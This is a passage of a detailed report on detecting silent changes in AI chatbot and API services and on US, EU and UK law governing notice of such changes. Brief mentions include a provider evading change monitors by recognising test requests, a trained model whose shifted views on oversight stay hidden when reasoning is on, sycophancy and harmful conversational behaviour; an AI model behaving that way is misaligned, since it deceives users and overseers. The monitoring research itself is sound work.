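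None of the flagged changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. If those endpoints had changed as often as the average one, the monitoring would probably have flagged about six changes, so this is good evidence that they were relatively stable. The finding applies to OpenAI's API, not to ChatGPT. It is also consistent with the shift that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1 between September 2025 and September 2026, because the monitoring covered only the first part of that year and looked for large shifts. One of the two changes on Azure was to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which suggests that the host can matter as much as the developer.

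Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues had asked some providers about earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No company denied making a change.

The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognize the "x" requests and keep returning the old response.

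### Methods that need only the text

Model equality testing compares two samples of completions and doesn't need log probabilities. The tester usually collects about 10 completions for each of 25 prompts and counts the positions at which two completions have the same character or token. If nothing has changed, completions from different samples should match as often as completions from the same sample. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower numerical precision and hidden watermarks, but it was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models against the published weights and found that 11 differed. Each test on a set of prompts cost less than $1.

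Later results are less favorable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test's power to detect quantized copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The paper also found that different serving software could set off the test even when the model was the same. This is a false alarm if the customer wants to know whether the host is running the right model, but a correct result if the customer wants to know whether anything has changed.

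In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that uses only output tokens but is nearly as sensitive as using log probabilities. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, then set the temperature as low as possible. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update puts one ahead by 0.05 in logit. Its probability rises only from 50% to 51% at T = 1, but to over 99% at T = 0.01, so a few requests can reveal the change.

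A tester can look for prompts that produce varying answers by sending many random short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester records 50 responses to each of five such prompts as a baseline, then collects three responses to each at every later check. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because a prompt evenly split between two answers produces them a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts at once is about 1 in 1,000. In laboratory tests with hourly checks, the method reached a score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best competing method that used only text cost $67 to reach 0.88.

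The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change was not silent, because it matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The entry recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The sample excluded expensive endpoints and provides little evidence about the leading closed models. About a fifth of the 131 endpoints in a wider search had no usable prompts. The method also fails where a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token.

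*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third text-only method, which uses the same prompts for every endpoint. A program sends 800 short requests, converts the responses into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and measures their distance from a baseline set. It applies a permutation test to the distance, as Chauvin and colleagues do, and accumulates evidence over successive checks. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower precision at the first check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The team also runs the tool and publishes its results.

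In November 2025 the tool monitored Moonshot's model Kimi K2 on several hosts. It detected no changes on Moonshot's own endpoint but raised an alarm at almost every check of DeepInfra's. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may be unstable all the time, with no single event causing the alarms.

The newest text-only test is also cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to make five simple choices, such as picking a number or a color, 50 times each. Models differ in which answers they give most often. The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. They designed the test to catch resellers that substitute one model for another, a much larger change than one step of fine-tuning. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to an agent's choice of tools, where a change could matter even if the agent's prose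 stayed the same.

All these methods need a baseline. For an open-weight model, a tester can run the published weights at any time. For a closed model, the only record of the old behavior is usually a sample that someone took before the change. A user who starts collecting evidence after noticing a decline is too late to record the old behavior.

### Changes seen from the chat window

Chatbot subscribers usually cannot set the temperature or see log probabilities, but a team can still detect a change by asking the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used this method on Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's chat interface for 29 days. The model usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. Because a model's statements about itself are unreliable, the study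 also checked whether its other behavior differed on those days.

On six of the 29 days, the model's comments were about 16% longer, and it rated proposed reforms as having smaller effects. In a permutation test over all 475,020 ways to choose six days out of 29, fewer than 1 in 10,000 gave as large a difference in length. The researchers infer that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name on those days. A user could have noticed only by asking the model about itself.

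*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a more dramatic change, but its evidence is weaker. In August 2025, GPT-5 in the API showed about ten times as many harmful behaviors as helpful ones in long test conversations, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. A different team ran the August test, so a difference in method could explain some of the gap. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two tests, which makes that explanation less likely. Kaplan notes that the GPT-5 name was an alias, so OpenAI may have pointed it to a different model.

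### What a detected change proves

A very low p-value is good evidence that a service's output has changed, but it does not show what caused the change. Miao and colleagues state that their test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, tools or other changes in serving. Log-probability tracking cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none discloses in its API responses how it routed a request. Testers have learned the cause mainly when a company told them. In December 2025, for example, the host Parasail confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

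The reason for a change is even harder to establish. A provider might lower a model's precision to save money, to cope with a chip shortage, or by mistake, and the output would be the same in each case.

A detected change does not prove that anyone was worse off. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but about equally accurate, often because they failed in different ways. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change on the host Chutes that altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A more sensitive test will find more changes that no user would notice or that users would welcome.

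A test that finds no change does not prove that the model is the same. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was partly harmful. Its answers to questions about self-interest and oversight shifted steadily as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on they looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. Someone who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed most of the change.

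To show that a change did harm, a user has to measure results on the tasks that matter to them, which again takes thousands of trials. Terms of service may also prevent this, since six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking in some form. A cheap monitor can at least date the change and so indicate when a full comparison is worth paying for. With a closed model, though, the old version may be gone by the time the monitor detects a change, and the comparison is then possible only if someone has already tested the old version.

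## When does US law require notice of a change in a service?

A user who can prove that an AI service changed must also show that the provider owed them notice. No general US statute requires companies to announce changes to a service, though a few states regulate the most advanced AI models. Users therefore depend mostly on contract law, which holds a provider to its promises, and on consumer protection law, which limits how the provider may sell the service and treat customers.

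### When the terms change

Under a fairly clear rule of contract law, a company cannot bind customers to new written terms without telling them. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the phone company Talk America had taken over Joe Douglas's long-distance service and posted a revised contract on its website. The new contract added charges, a ban on class actions and a clause requiring private arbitration of disputes. Douglas used the service for four more years without knowing about the change. When he sued, a lower court ordered him into arbitration, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It reasoned that nobody can accept an offer without knowing it exists, and that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes to their contract.

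Even with notice, a change may not be binding. Bank of America's customer agreements allowed the bank to change their terms, and it used that power to add an arbitration clause, which it mailed with monthly statements. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court refused to enforce the clause. The court reasoned that a company must use such a power in good faith, within the subjects the parties had in mind when they made the contract. The original agreements had not covered how to settle disputes, so customers could not have expected the bank to add terms on that subject.

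Companies often write that anyone who keeps using a service accepts its new terms. Amazon had such a clause in its 2016 terms for delivery drivers. It said it had emailed them new terms in 2019 but did not produce the email in court. The Ninth Circuit held in *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023) that Amazon had to prove it had given notice and had failed to do so, so the 2016 terms still applied. When a company can prove notice, continued use may well count as consent. The same court held in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*, an unpublished March 2026 decision about a maker of tracking devices, that users had accepted new terms by using the app after the company announced the terms by email.

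### When only the service changes

These cases are about which version of a contract applies. Douglas won the right to keep his old contract, but that right would not have helped a ChatGPT subscriber whose model began thinking less on January 10, 2026, because the subscriber's contract had not changed. Terms for online services usually let the provider modify the service and seldom promise any particular quality of answer.

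Under contract law, whether a provider may change a service's performance depends mainly on what it promised. If it promised a particular model and supplies a weaker one, it has broken the contract, and announcing the change does not by itself excuse the breach. If it promised only access to whatever it currently offers, the contract may allow a weaker model, and failing to announce the change does not make it a breach. The provider has a contractual duty to give notice mainly when it promised notice in the contract.

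Every contract under US law also carries a duty of good faith. A provider with discretion over its service may not use that discretion dishonestly or to defeat the purpose of the contract. But California's Supreme Court held in *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992) that the duty cannot forbid what a contract expressly permits. *Badie* is of limited help to subscribers of an AI service, because they expect the provider to update its models. A subscriber who paid for a full year to get one feature would have a better argument if the provider removed it a week later to save money.

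The rule against illusory promises gives companies a reason to promise notice when they reserve a power to change their terms. A promise is illusory if the person making it remains free not to perform, and it cannot support a contract. The video rental chain Blockbuster had reserved the right to change its online terms at any time, with or without notice. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas found its arbitration clause illusory because nothing stopped the company from rewriting the clause after a dispute had begun. The Texas Supreme Court had earlier upheld an employer's arbitration program in *In re Halliburton* (2002), partly because changes required ten days' notice and could not affect disputes the employer already knew about.

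The rule is much weaker against a decline in quality. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had the right to choose whether to market Tom Waits's recordings. A California appeals court declined to impose a good-faith limit on that choice because the company had also guaranteed certain payments, so it had made a real commitment. An AI provider that promises a month of access has also made a real commitment, even if it may alter the model. A court might intervene if the provider could take the money and supply nothing, but reducing a model's thinking time from 30 seconds to 20 is much less serious.

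### The deception test

Consumer protection law can prohibit conduct that the contract allows. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and consumers cannot sue under it, so the AI subscribers who brought lawsuits in 2026 needed other grounds. Many states have similar statutes that let consumers sue.

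The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. As summarized in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A representation can be express, as when a plan page names a model, or implied by wording and context. If the implied meaning is not evident, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand the claim that way. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, adds in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the FTC generally presumes express claims to be material, along with claims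 about central characteristics such as performance and safety, but has to take more care with other implied claims.

A half-truth is deceptive if the missing fact makes the rest misleading, but the FTC has been reluctant to treat plain silence as deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had for years failed to warn farmers adequately that opening the fuel cap on its tractors could make hot fuel spurt out. The FTC found this unfair but not deceptive, because the company's silence about such a rare danger had not conveyed a false message.

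The legal case against OpenAI's January 2026 cut to thinking time depends heavily on what the company had claimed. "Standard" and "Light" are vague labels, and subscribers may not read them as promises of a fixed amount of thinking. "Extended" suggests more thinking than Standard, which the setting may still have delivered after the cut. The FTC would have a much easier case if an advertisement had given a number of seconds. Without one, it could argue that OpenAI told a half-truth by continuing to sell a familiar setting without disclosing that it now did less. Materiality would be easy to prove for Extended, since people who choose it evidently care about thinking time.

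Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default effort is a weaker case because the company announced it. That leaves the phrase "sweet spot", which a court could well treat as puffery, vague praise that buyers are not expected to take literally.

An undisclosed switch of model fits the deception test better. Suppose a subscriber picks one model from a menu and another model answers, but the screen still shows the name of the chosen model. That name is close to an express claim, and it is false. Subscribers who chose that model presumably care which one they get. It matters little whether the substitute is better on average, because deception law protects the customer's choice. The provider also could not rely on a disclosure in its terms of service if the menu gives the opposite impression. By contrast, a developer who calls `chat-latest` can hardly claim to expect a fixed model, since OpenAI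 openly repoints that alias.

### The unfairness test

A practice can be unfair even if the company has made no false claims. Under the statutory test that EPIC quotes, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

An injury can be substantial if many people each lose a little. In *Orkin v. FTC* (1988), a pest control company had promised customers a fixed annual renewal fee and then raised it for about 207,000 of them, collecting over $7 million more in four years. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increase was unfair. If a silent change made a subscription worth $1 less a month to each of a million people, they would lose $12 million a year. But Orkin had broken an explicit promise about price, so the loss was easy to calculate.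 To put a dollar value on slightly worse answers, the FTC would need evidence about quality, and the best evidence would probably have to come from the provider's own tests.

Whether users could avoid the injury depends largely on notice. Claude Code users who learned of the new default could usually switch back to high effort, but ChatGPT subscribers in January 2026 did not know there was anything to avoid. They could have moved to a competitor, but Sayyed points out that alternatives do not make an injury avoidable if the practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. This makes silence much more important in the unfairness test than in contract law. The FTC also faces a tradeoff, because the smallest declines are the hardest for users to detect but the least likely to cause substantial injury.

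The last element favors providers that lower a default, because faster answers benefit users and lower computing costs may allow higher usage limits or lower prices. The FTC could reply that an announcement would have preserved those benefits and let users who preferred slower answers choose them. The accidental cut to Extended thinking is harder to defend on these grounds, but the FTC would be unlikely to pursue a mistake that the company found, corrected and disclosed within a month.

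For a switch of models, the outcome depends on whether the new model is weaker. If it is, a covert switch could cause users real losses that they cannot trace, especially if their own software depends on the old model. A covert switch to an equally good model could still be deceptive, but it might injure hardly anyone.

### Gateway Learning and quietly changed terms

The FTC has acted against companies that changed their rules quietly, but its best-known case is about personal data. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had told customers it would not rent or sell their information without explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting that information to marketers, including the age ranges and genders of customers' children. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to data it had already collected.

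In 2004, the FTC alleged that the original promise was false, that the retroactive change was unfair, and that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking its promise to tell them of the change. To settle, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to apply material changes to data it already held unless customers consented.

Twenty years later, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI in a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*. The post is about companies that loosen their data practices, for example by starting to train AI on customers' data, and disclose this only in a quiet, retroactive amendment. It does not address silent changes in how a service behaves.

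The focus on data makes sense because customers who gave Gateway their information could not take it back when the policy changed. A subscriber who dislikes a new model can cancel and lose only the rest of the paid period. Someone who has paid for a year in advance or built a product on the old behavior is more like Gateway's customers, since they also relied on the old arrangement and can't easily undo that. But neither Gateway nor the 2024 post establishes a duty to announce changes in how a product performs.

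A different FTC staff post, on companies that sell access to models, is slightly more relevant. In it, staff warn these companies to keep their commitments wherever they made them, including in promotional materials and online marketplaces, and not to omit material facts that would affect whether customers buy. Those principles could apply to a model's identity or performance, although the post's examples are about privacy. Staff posts do not create legal duties.

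### The FTC's 2026 draft on suppressed accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on how AI systems behave. A December 2025 executive order had required the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) announced that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives.

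In the draft, the FTC argues that AI companies' advertising implies that their systems aim for the best output possible within technological and resource constraints. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, lists some of the FTC's evidence, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC argues that consumers rely on this implied claim, citing a report that over 90% of users do not check AI outputs further. If a company then trains its model to pursue a different aim without disclosing it, the FTC considers the implied claim false.

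The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices". The draft also mentions changes made under political or public pressure or to avoid liability under state law, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. The FTC accepts that AI systems serve several goals at once, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and that consumers often expect this. It exempts restrictions on speech that the First Amendment does not protect and restrictions made for cybersecurity. Ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements caused by the technology's limitations, are not deceptive in themselves, but a company must not misrepresent how common they are.

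A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the FTC sets a high standard. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that the disclosure must be clear enough to change the impression consumers would otherwise form. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and a single notice that is later moved into fine print probably isn't either. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. By that standard, an entry in a changelog that few subscribers read would often be too little, while a label on each affected answer would probably be enough. Arnold & Porter, also a law firm, considers it unclear in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, or how often it would have to repeat a disclosure.

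The draft would not create a general duty to announce changes. The FTC compares a system with what consumers expect of it, and its earlier behavior matters only if it shaped those expectations. A company could therefore be liable for steering its model toward an undisclosed aim since launch, even if it never changed the model. If a company suddenly made its model worse but had no undisclosed aim, it might not be liable.

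The FTC also claims that Section 5 overrides some state laws. Its main example is Colorado's revised AI law, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and may make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. The FTC fears that companies will alter accurate outputs to avoid that liability. It argues that doing so without telling users would be deceptive, and that complying with state law would be no defense. It also argues that a state law requiring such deception is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it without expressly saying so.

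### Objections to the draft

EPIC wants the FTC to withdraw the draft. It argues that only Congress could displace state AI laws in this way, and that Congress has repeatedly declined to. It also rejects the idea that complying with those laws deceives anyone, because reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate. EPIC adds that algorithmic discrimination is itself likely to be unfair under Section 5, since people denied a job or a home seldom choose the software that screened them. The argument about Congress is stronger than the one about deception. Consumers can expect a company to obey the law without knowing how it has altered its outputs, and some might still be misled about that.

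Sayyed accepts that hidden, material departures from a company's claims can deceive, but thinks the FTC has skipped most of the proof. The FTC derives one promise for a whole industry from different companies' slogans, many of which are puffery. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI answers, but not what they believe about how companies train their models. The FTC then presumes that the implied promise is material, which its 1983 policy allows only for certain kinds of claims. Its evidence that companies train models to distort facts is a single news report about one employee's remarks.

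He also finds the exemptions arbitrary, because an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from their goal as much as an answer shaped by an undisclosed concern for equity. He disagrees with the FTC on preemption, arguing that Colorado's law does not conflict with federal law because a company can obey both. It can comply with Colorado's law and tell users that it has done so, and the FTC itself accepts that disclosure prevents deception.

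Other critics object that the FTC has no neutral standard for measuring distortion. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), from another law firm, argues that a model has no natural state before its developers shape it, and that many questions have no single best answer. In its test, three chatbots gave three different, defensible lists of the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. The lack of a neutral standard is a serious problem for a general rule about accuracy, but much less of one for silent changes, because the earlier version of the service provides a baseline. One can check whether a model now does worse on the same programming tasks without deciding what a neutral model would be.

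The draft also raises free speech problems. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a joint filing with two other organizations that the draft would have the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), filed by a technology policy think tank, compares AI companies to encyclopedia publishers, which promised accuracy and impartiality without the FTC policing their contents. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats even OpenAI's rollback of its sycophantic model as an editorial decision. If courts agree, the government will have little power over how a company tunes its model's answers. It would have more room to require factual notices, because the Supreme Court allows some compelled disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information in commerce. A notice such as "We reduced thinking time on January 10" is much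 closer to that category than an admission of ideological bias.

### Would the draft cover a change made to save money?

Suppose a provider halves thinking time at an unchanged setting to save money on computing, tells nobody, and continues to advertise the best answers it can give. The draft's wording partly supports a claim of deception. According to ZwillGen, the FTC's test is whether a company intentionally produces "a worse output in service of another objective", and saving money is another objective. Szóka and colleagues quote a passage in which the FTC calls a company's motives irrelevant and gives profit as an example of a motive.

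The provider would answer that it had promised only the best output its resources allowed. The FTC's wording, quoted in a comment by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) joined by 20 other attorneys general, limits the promise by "technological and resource constraints" and excuses hallucinations that come from limitations "that AI systems necessarily reflect". A shortage of chips is plainly such a constraint, but a decision to spend less in order to raise profits is not, or at least should not be. Otherwise a provider could limit its own resources as much as it liked, and the implied promise would mean nothing.

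In practice, a provider's limitations are hard to separate from its choices. A provider may use computing power saved on one group of users to serve another group or train its next model, and it can describe any of these choices as a response to scarcity. The attorneys general warn that developers may in time be able to prevent hallucinations by design, so what is now a limitation could become a choice. Mistakes are already partly a result of providers' choices, because a model may make more of them when its provider allows it less thinking time.

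The draft could therefore cover a deliberate, undisclosed cut made for profit, but the FTC would have to overcome the wording about resources and prove that consumers understood the advertising the way the agency claims. OpenAI's deliberate cuts and Anthropic's lower default would be harder cases, because both companies gave speed as a reason, and users may expect a provider to balance speed against quality. The draft also fits poorly with accidents, such as the cut to Extended thinking, and with unattributed changes, because nobody chose a hidden objective.

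The safeguard that Anthropic initially concealed in Claude Fable 5 fits much better, because the company deliberately weakened some answers and disclosed this only deep in the system card. The FTC considers that sort of disclosure inadequate. Anthropic could argue that the safeguard was for safety, but the exemptions for cybersecurity and unprotected speech do not obviously cover it. Anthropic had already made the safeguard visible by the time the FTC published its draft.

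### Has the FTC adopted the draft?

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August 2026. The comment period closed on July 31. As of August 31, the Federal Register entry described it as a "proposed policy statement" and gave no effective date. A final version would probably appear as a separate notice, so the FTC could have adopted one without the entry changing, but there is no public sign that it has.

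The draft policy statement would not become a binding rule if the FTC adopted it. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls policy statements the least binding of the FTC's tools and notes that the agency does not normally seek comments on drafts of them. To impose a general duty, the FTC would have to conduct a formal rulemaking, with hearings and court review. Otherwise it would have to bring individual cases and prove each element of deception under existing law.

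## What does European and UK law require when a digital service changes?

Under US law, a subscriber has to argue from promises and advertisements, but the European Union has a specific rule for changes to digital services. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), commonly called the Digital Content Directive, sets the conditions under which a trader may modify a digital service during a contract. It applies to contracts made since January 1, 2022, through the national laws that implement it. Those laws may not be stricter or looser on this point, since the directive's preamble calls for full harmonisation of the rules on modification.

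### Which services and users the directive covers

A chatbot fits the directive's definition of a digital service, which includes any service that lets a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form. The definition excludes work that a person does and then delivers digitally, such as a lawyer's emailed advice.

The directive applies only to customers who are individuals acting outside any trade or profession. Someone who uses a coding agent to build a game for fun is a consumer, but a freelancer who uses it for clients generally is not, and neither is a company that calls the API. Many of the programmers who complained about Claude Code in 2026 would have had no rights under the directive.

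The directive also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying money, unless the provider uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. Training new models is a separate use, so the directive covers users of a free chatbot whose provider trains new models on their personal data. A user who switches off training may lose this protection if the provider then uses their data only for the two exempt purposes.

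### The conditions for a modification

Article 19 applies to modifications beyond those needed to keep the service at the standard the provider must meet. The contract must allow such a modification and give a valid reason for it. The article does not define a valid reason, but the directive's preamble gives examples, including a new technical environment, an increased number of users and other important operational reasons. A provider short of chips could plausibly rely on an increased number of users. It is less clear whether saving money qualifies. It might count as an operational reason, but if any saving were a valid reason, the condition would exclude very little.

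The modification must not cost the consumer anything extra, and the provider must inform the consumer of it "in a clear and comprehensible manner". The duty to inform applies even to minor changes and improvements, so on a plain reading of the text, a deliberate silent change to a consumer chatbot is unlawful in the EU. The remaining doubt is about what counts as a modification. Halving a model's thinking time surely counts, but moving the model to new chips that produce the same answers probably doesn't.

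The basic duty to inform doesn't specify a deadline. But informing consumers is a condition for making the change, so the natural reading is that the provider must do so by the time the change takes effect. On this reading, OpenAI was 25 days late in telling its European consumers about the deliberate cuts to thinking time in January 2026.

If the modification causes more than minor harm to the consumer's access to the service or use of it, the provider must also inform the consumer reasonably in advance on a durable medium. A durable medium is one that holds information addressed personally to the consumer and lets them store it and later reproduce it unchanged. An email qualifies, but a public changelog doesn't, because it isn't addressed to the consumer personally and the provider can rewrite it. The message must describe the modification, state when it will happen, and explain the consumer's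 right to leave or to keep the old version. The directive doesn't specify how many days count as "reasonably in advance".

The consumer can then terminate the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the information or of the modification, whichever is later. After a silent change the consumer has received no information, so the 30 days have arguably not begun, and the right to terminate may stay open indefinitely.

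According to the preamble, the harm from a change is judged objectively, by the purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its type, rather than by one user's experience. A change that ruins a chatbot for one subscriber's unusual hobby may therefore still be minor.

A consumer has no right to terminate if they can keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and it still meets the required standard. Anthropic's lowering of the default effort setting in Claude Code probably qualified for this exception in the command-line program, where users could switch back, but not in the desktop app, where Pro subscribers could not. The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT would not qualify either, because the model remained in the API, which is a separate product with separate charges.

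A provider cannot use its terms of service to avoid these rules. Under Article 22, a term that weakens the consumer's rights is not binding if the consumer agreed to it before the provider drew attention to the modification. A term agreed to afterward can be binding. Users usually accept all future changes when they sign up, which is close to the reverse of this rule.

### The standard the service has to meet

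Article 8 sets a minimum standard of quality, which the directive calls conformity. The service must be fit for the purposes for which services of its type are normally used. It must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that the consumer may reasonably expect. Public statements, including advertising, count toward those expectations unless the provider shows that it could not have known of them, that it had corrected them before the sale, or that they could not have influenced the decision to buy. Under Article 7, the service must also match the description and quality in the contract.

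The service must also match any trial version or preview the provider offered before the sale. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, since many people try a model before they subscribe. A trial gives them a specific standard to compare the service against, which an industry-wide norm seldom does.

A subscription service must conform for the whole period of the contract, and the provider must tell consumers about the updates needed to keep it in conformity and supply those updates. The provider is liable for any lack of conformity during that period, whatever the cause and even if the provider was not careless. If a cloud company's faulty machines caused the problem, the provider still owes the consumer a remedy and can then pursue the cloud company under national law.

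The provider can depart from Article 8 only if, when the contract was made, it told the consumer specifically which characteristic would fall short and the consumer expressly and separately accepted this. A general warning that "quality may vary" does not lower the standard.

The burden of proof also favors consumers. If a fault becomes apparent during a subscription, Article 12 requires the provider to prove that the service was in conformity during that time. Under the preamble, the consumer should still supply evidence that the service is not in conformity, but does not have to show when the fault arose. Consumers therefore need more than an impression that answers have become worse, but they do not have to find the cause.

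### Is an accidental decline a modification?

OpenAI reduced Extended thinking by mistake in January 2026. Article 19 does not specify whether a mistake can be a modification, and one can argue it either way. The trader "may modify" the service under certain conditions, which assume that somebody decided to make the change. A contract cannot state a valid reason for a bug, and a provider cannot give advance notice of a change it does not know about. On the other hand, the right to terminate depends on how the modification affects the consumer, not on what the provider intended. If only deliberate changes counted, a careless provider would have fewer duties than a careful one.

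The first reading fits the text better, and the directive's remedies support it even more strongly. A consumer's remedy for a modification is to end the contract, whereas for a lack of conformity under Article 8 the consumer can first require the provider to repair the service, free of charge and within a reasonable time, which is what most people want after an accident.

If repair is impossible or disproportionately expensive, or the provider fails to do it, the consumer can choose between a lower price and termination. The reduction reflects the service's loss in value and covers only the period when the service fell short. A paying consumer cannot terminate over a minor fault, but the provider must prove that the fault was minor. Consumers who provide personal data instead of money have no price to reduce. They can terminate even over a minor fault, although this right adds little for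 someone who could have stopped using a free chatbot anyway.

An unattributed change fits Article 8 even better, because conformity depends on the state of the service, not on how it got there. If a chatbot has fallen below the standard through many small changes, heavier load or faults nobody can identify, the provider is liable. Even if it never learns the cause, it must restore the quality, for example by letting the model reason for longer. The provider would have a defense if the service had stayed the same and the user's tasks had become harder.

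Article 8 compares the service with what is normal or advertised, not with its own past performance. Suppose an excellent chatbot becomes an average one. If the provider did this deliberately, Article 19 applies and the provider has to inform consumers. If it happened by accident or without any identifiable cause, the service may still be in conformity, and if an accidental change doesn't count as a modification, Article 19 doesn't apply either. Subscribers would then have a worse service and no remedy under the directive.

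### A EUR 20 chatbot that gets worse at coding

Suppose a hobbyist pays EUR 20 a month for a chatbot that solves 80% of everyday coding tasks. The provider advertises that it solves 75%. In the last days of April, four things happen:

| Event | Success rate afterward |
|---|---|
| The provider lowers the default thinking time and lists this in its changelog | 76% |
| It adds an instruction to keep answers short and tells nobody | 73% |
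| A bug makes the chatbot forget parts of long conversations | 68% |
| The rate drifts down further for no known reason | 64% |

The provider decided on the first two changes, so Article 19 applies to them. The shorter thinking time may be lawful if the contract gives speed as a reason for modifications and the changelog informs consumers clearly enough. The instruction to be brief is unlawful because the provider told nobody about it.

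It is less certain whether the subscriber can terminate under Article 19. Losses of four and three points may each be minor, but the combined loss of seven may not be. The article refers to "the modification" in the singular and does not specify whether to add several together. A court would have good reason to add them, since a provider could otherwise split a large reduction into small steps and never have to give advance notice. It would be harder to include the bug and the drift, which may not count as modifications.

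Under Article 8, the subscriber does not need to separate the four events. The service solves 64% of tasks, and the provider has to raise that to the 75% it advertised. If it does not do so in May or June, the subscriber can ask for a price reduction. The success rate is about 15% below the advertised rate, so if value falls in proportion, the reduction is about EUR 3 a month, or EUR 6 in total. A court might choose a different figure, because the service does more than coding and because a wrong answer can do more harm than good.

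A subscriber who terminates the contract would recover much more. Article 16 entitles the consumer to a refund of the price paid for the period when the service was not in conformity, and under Article 17 the consumer owes nothing for using it during that time. A subscriber who leaves at the end of June would therefore get back EUR 40 within 14 days, unless the provider proves that the shortfall was minor. Staying would bring only EUR 6, so an annoyed subscriber has a strong reason to leave.

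Evidence is also easier to collect for Article 8. To have an 80% chance of showing that a service performing at 64% falls short of 75%, the subscriber needs about 130 representative tasks and can run them all after noticing the problem. To show that the first change alone lowered success from 80% to 76%, they would need about 1,680 tasks before the change and another 1,680 after it.

The subscriber's case could fail without the 75% figure, because providers take on more liability by publishing precise claims about quality than by publishing slogans. If the provider had advertised only "a brilliant coding partner", the subscriber would have to show what is normal for a chatbot at that price. If competitors solve between 60% and 70% of such tasks, then 64% is normal, even though this chatbot's success rate has fallen by a fifth.

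Few people will sue over EUR 6 or even EUR 40. The directive therefore requires each country to let at least one kind of body, such as a public authority or a consumer organization, take enforcement action.

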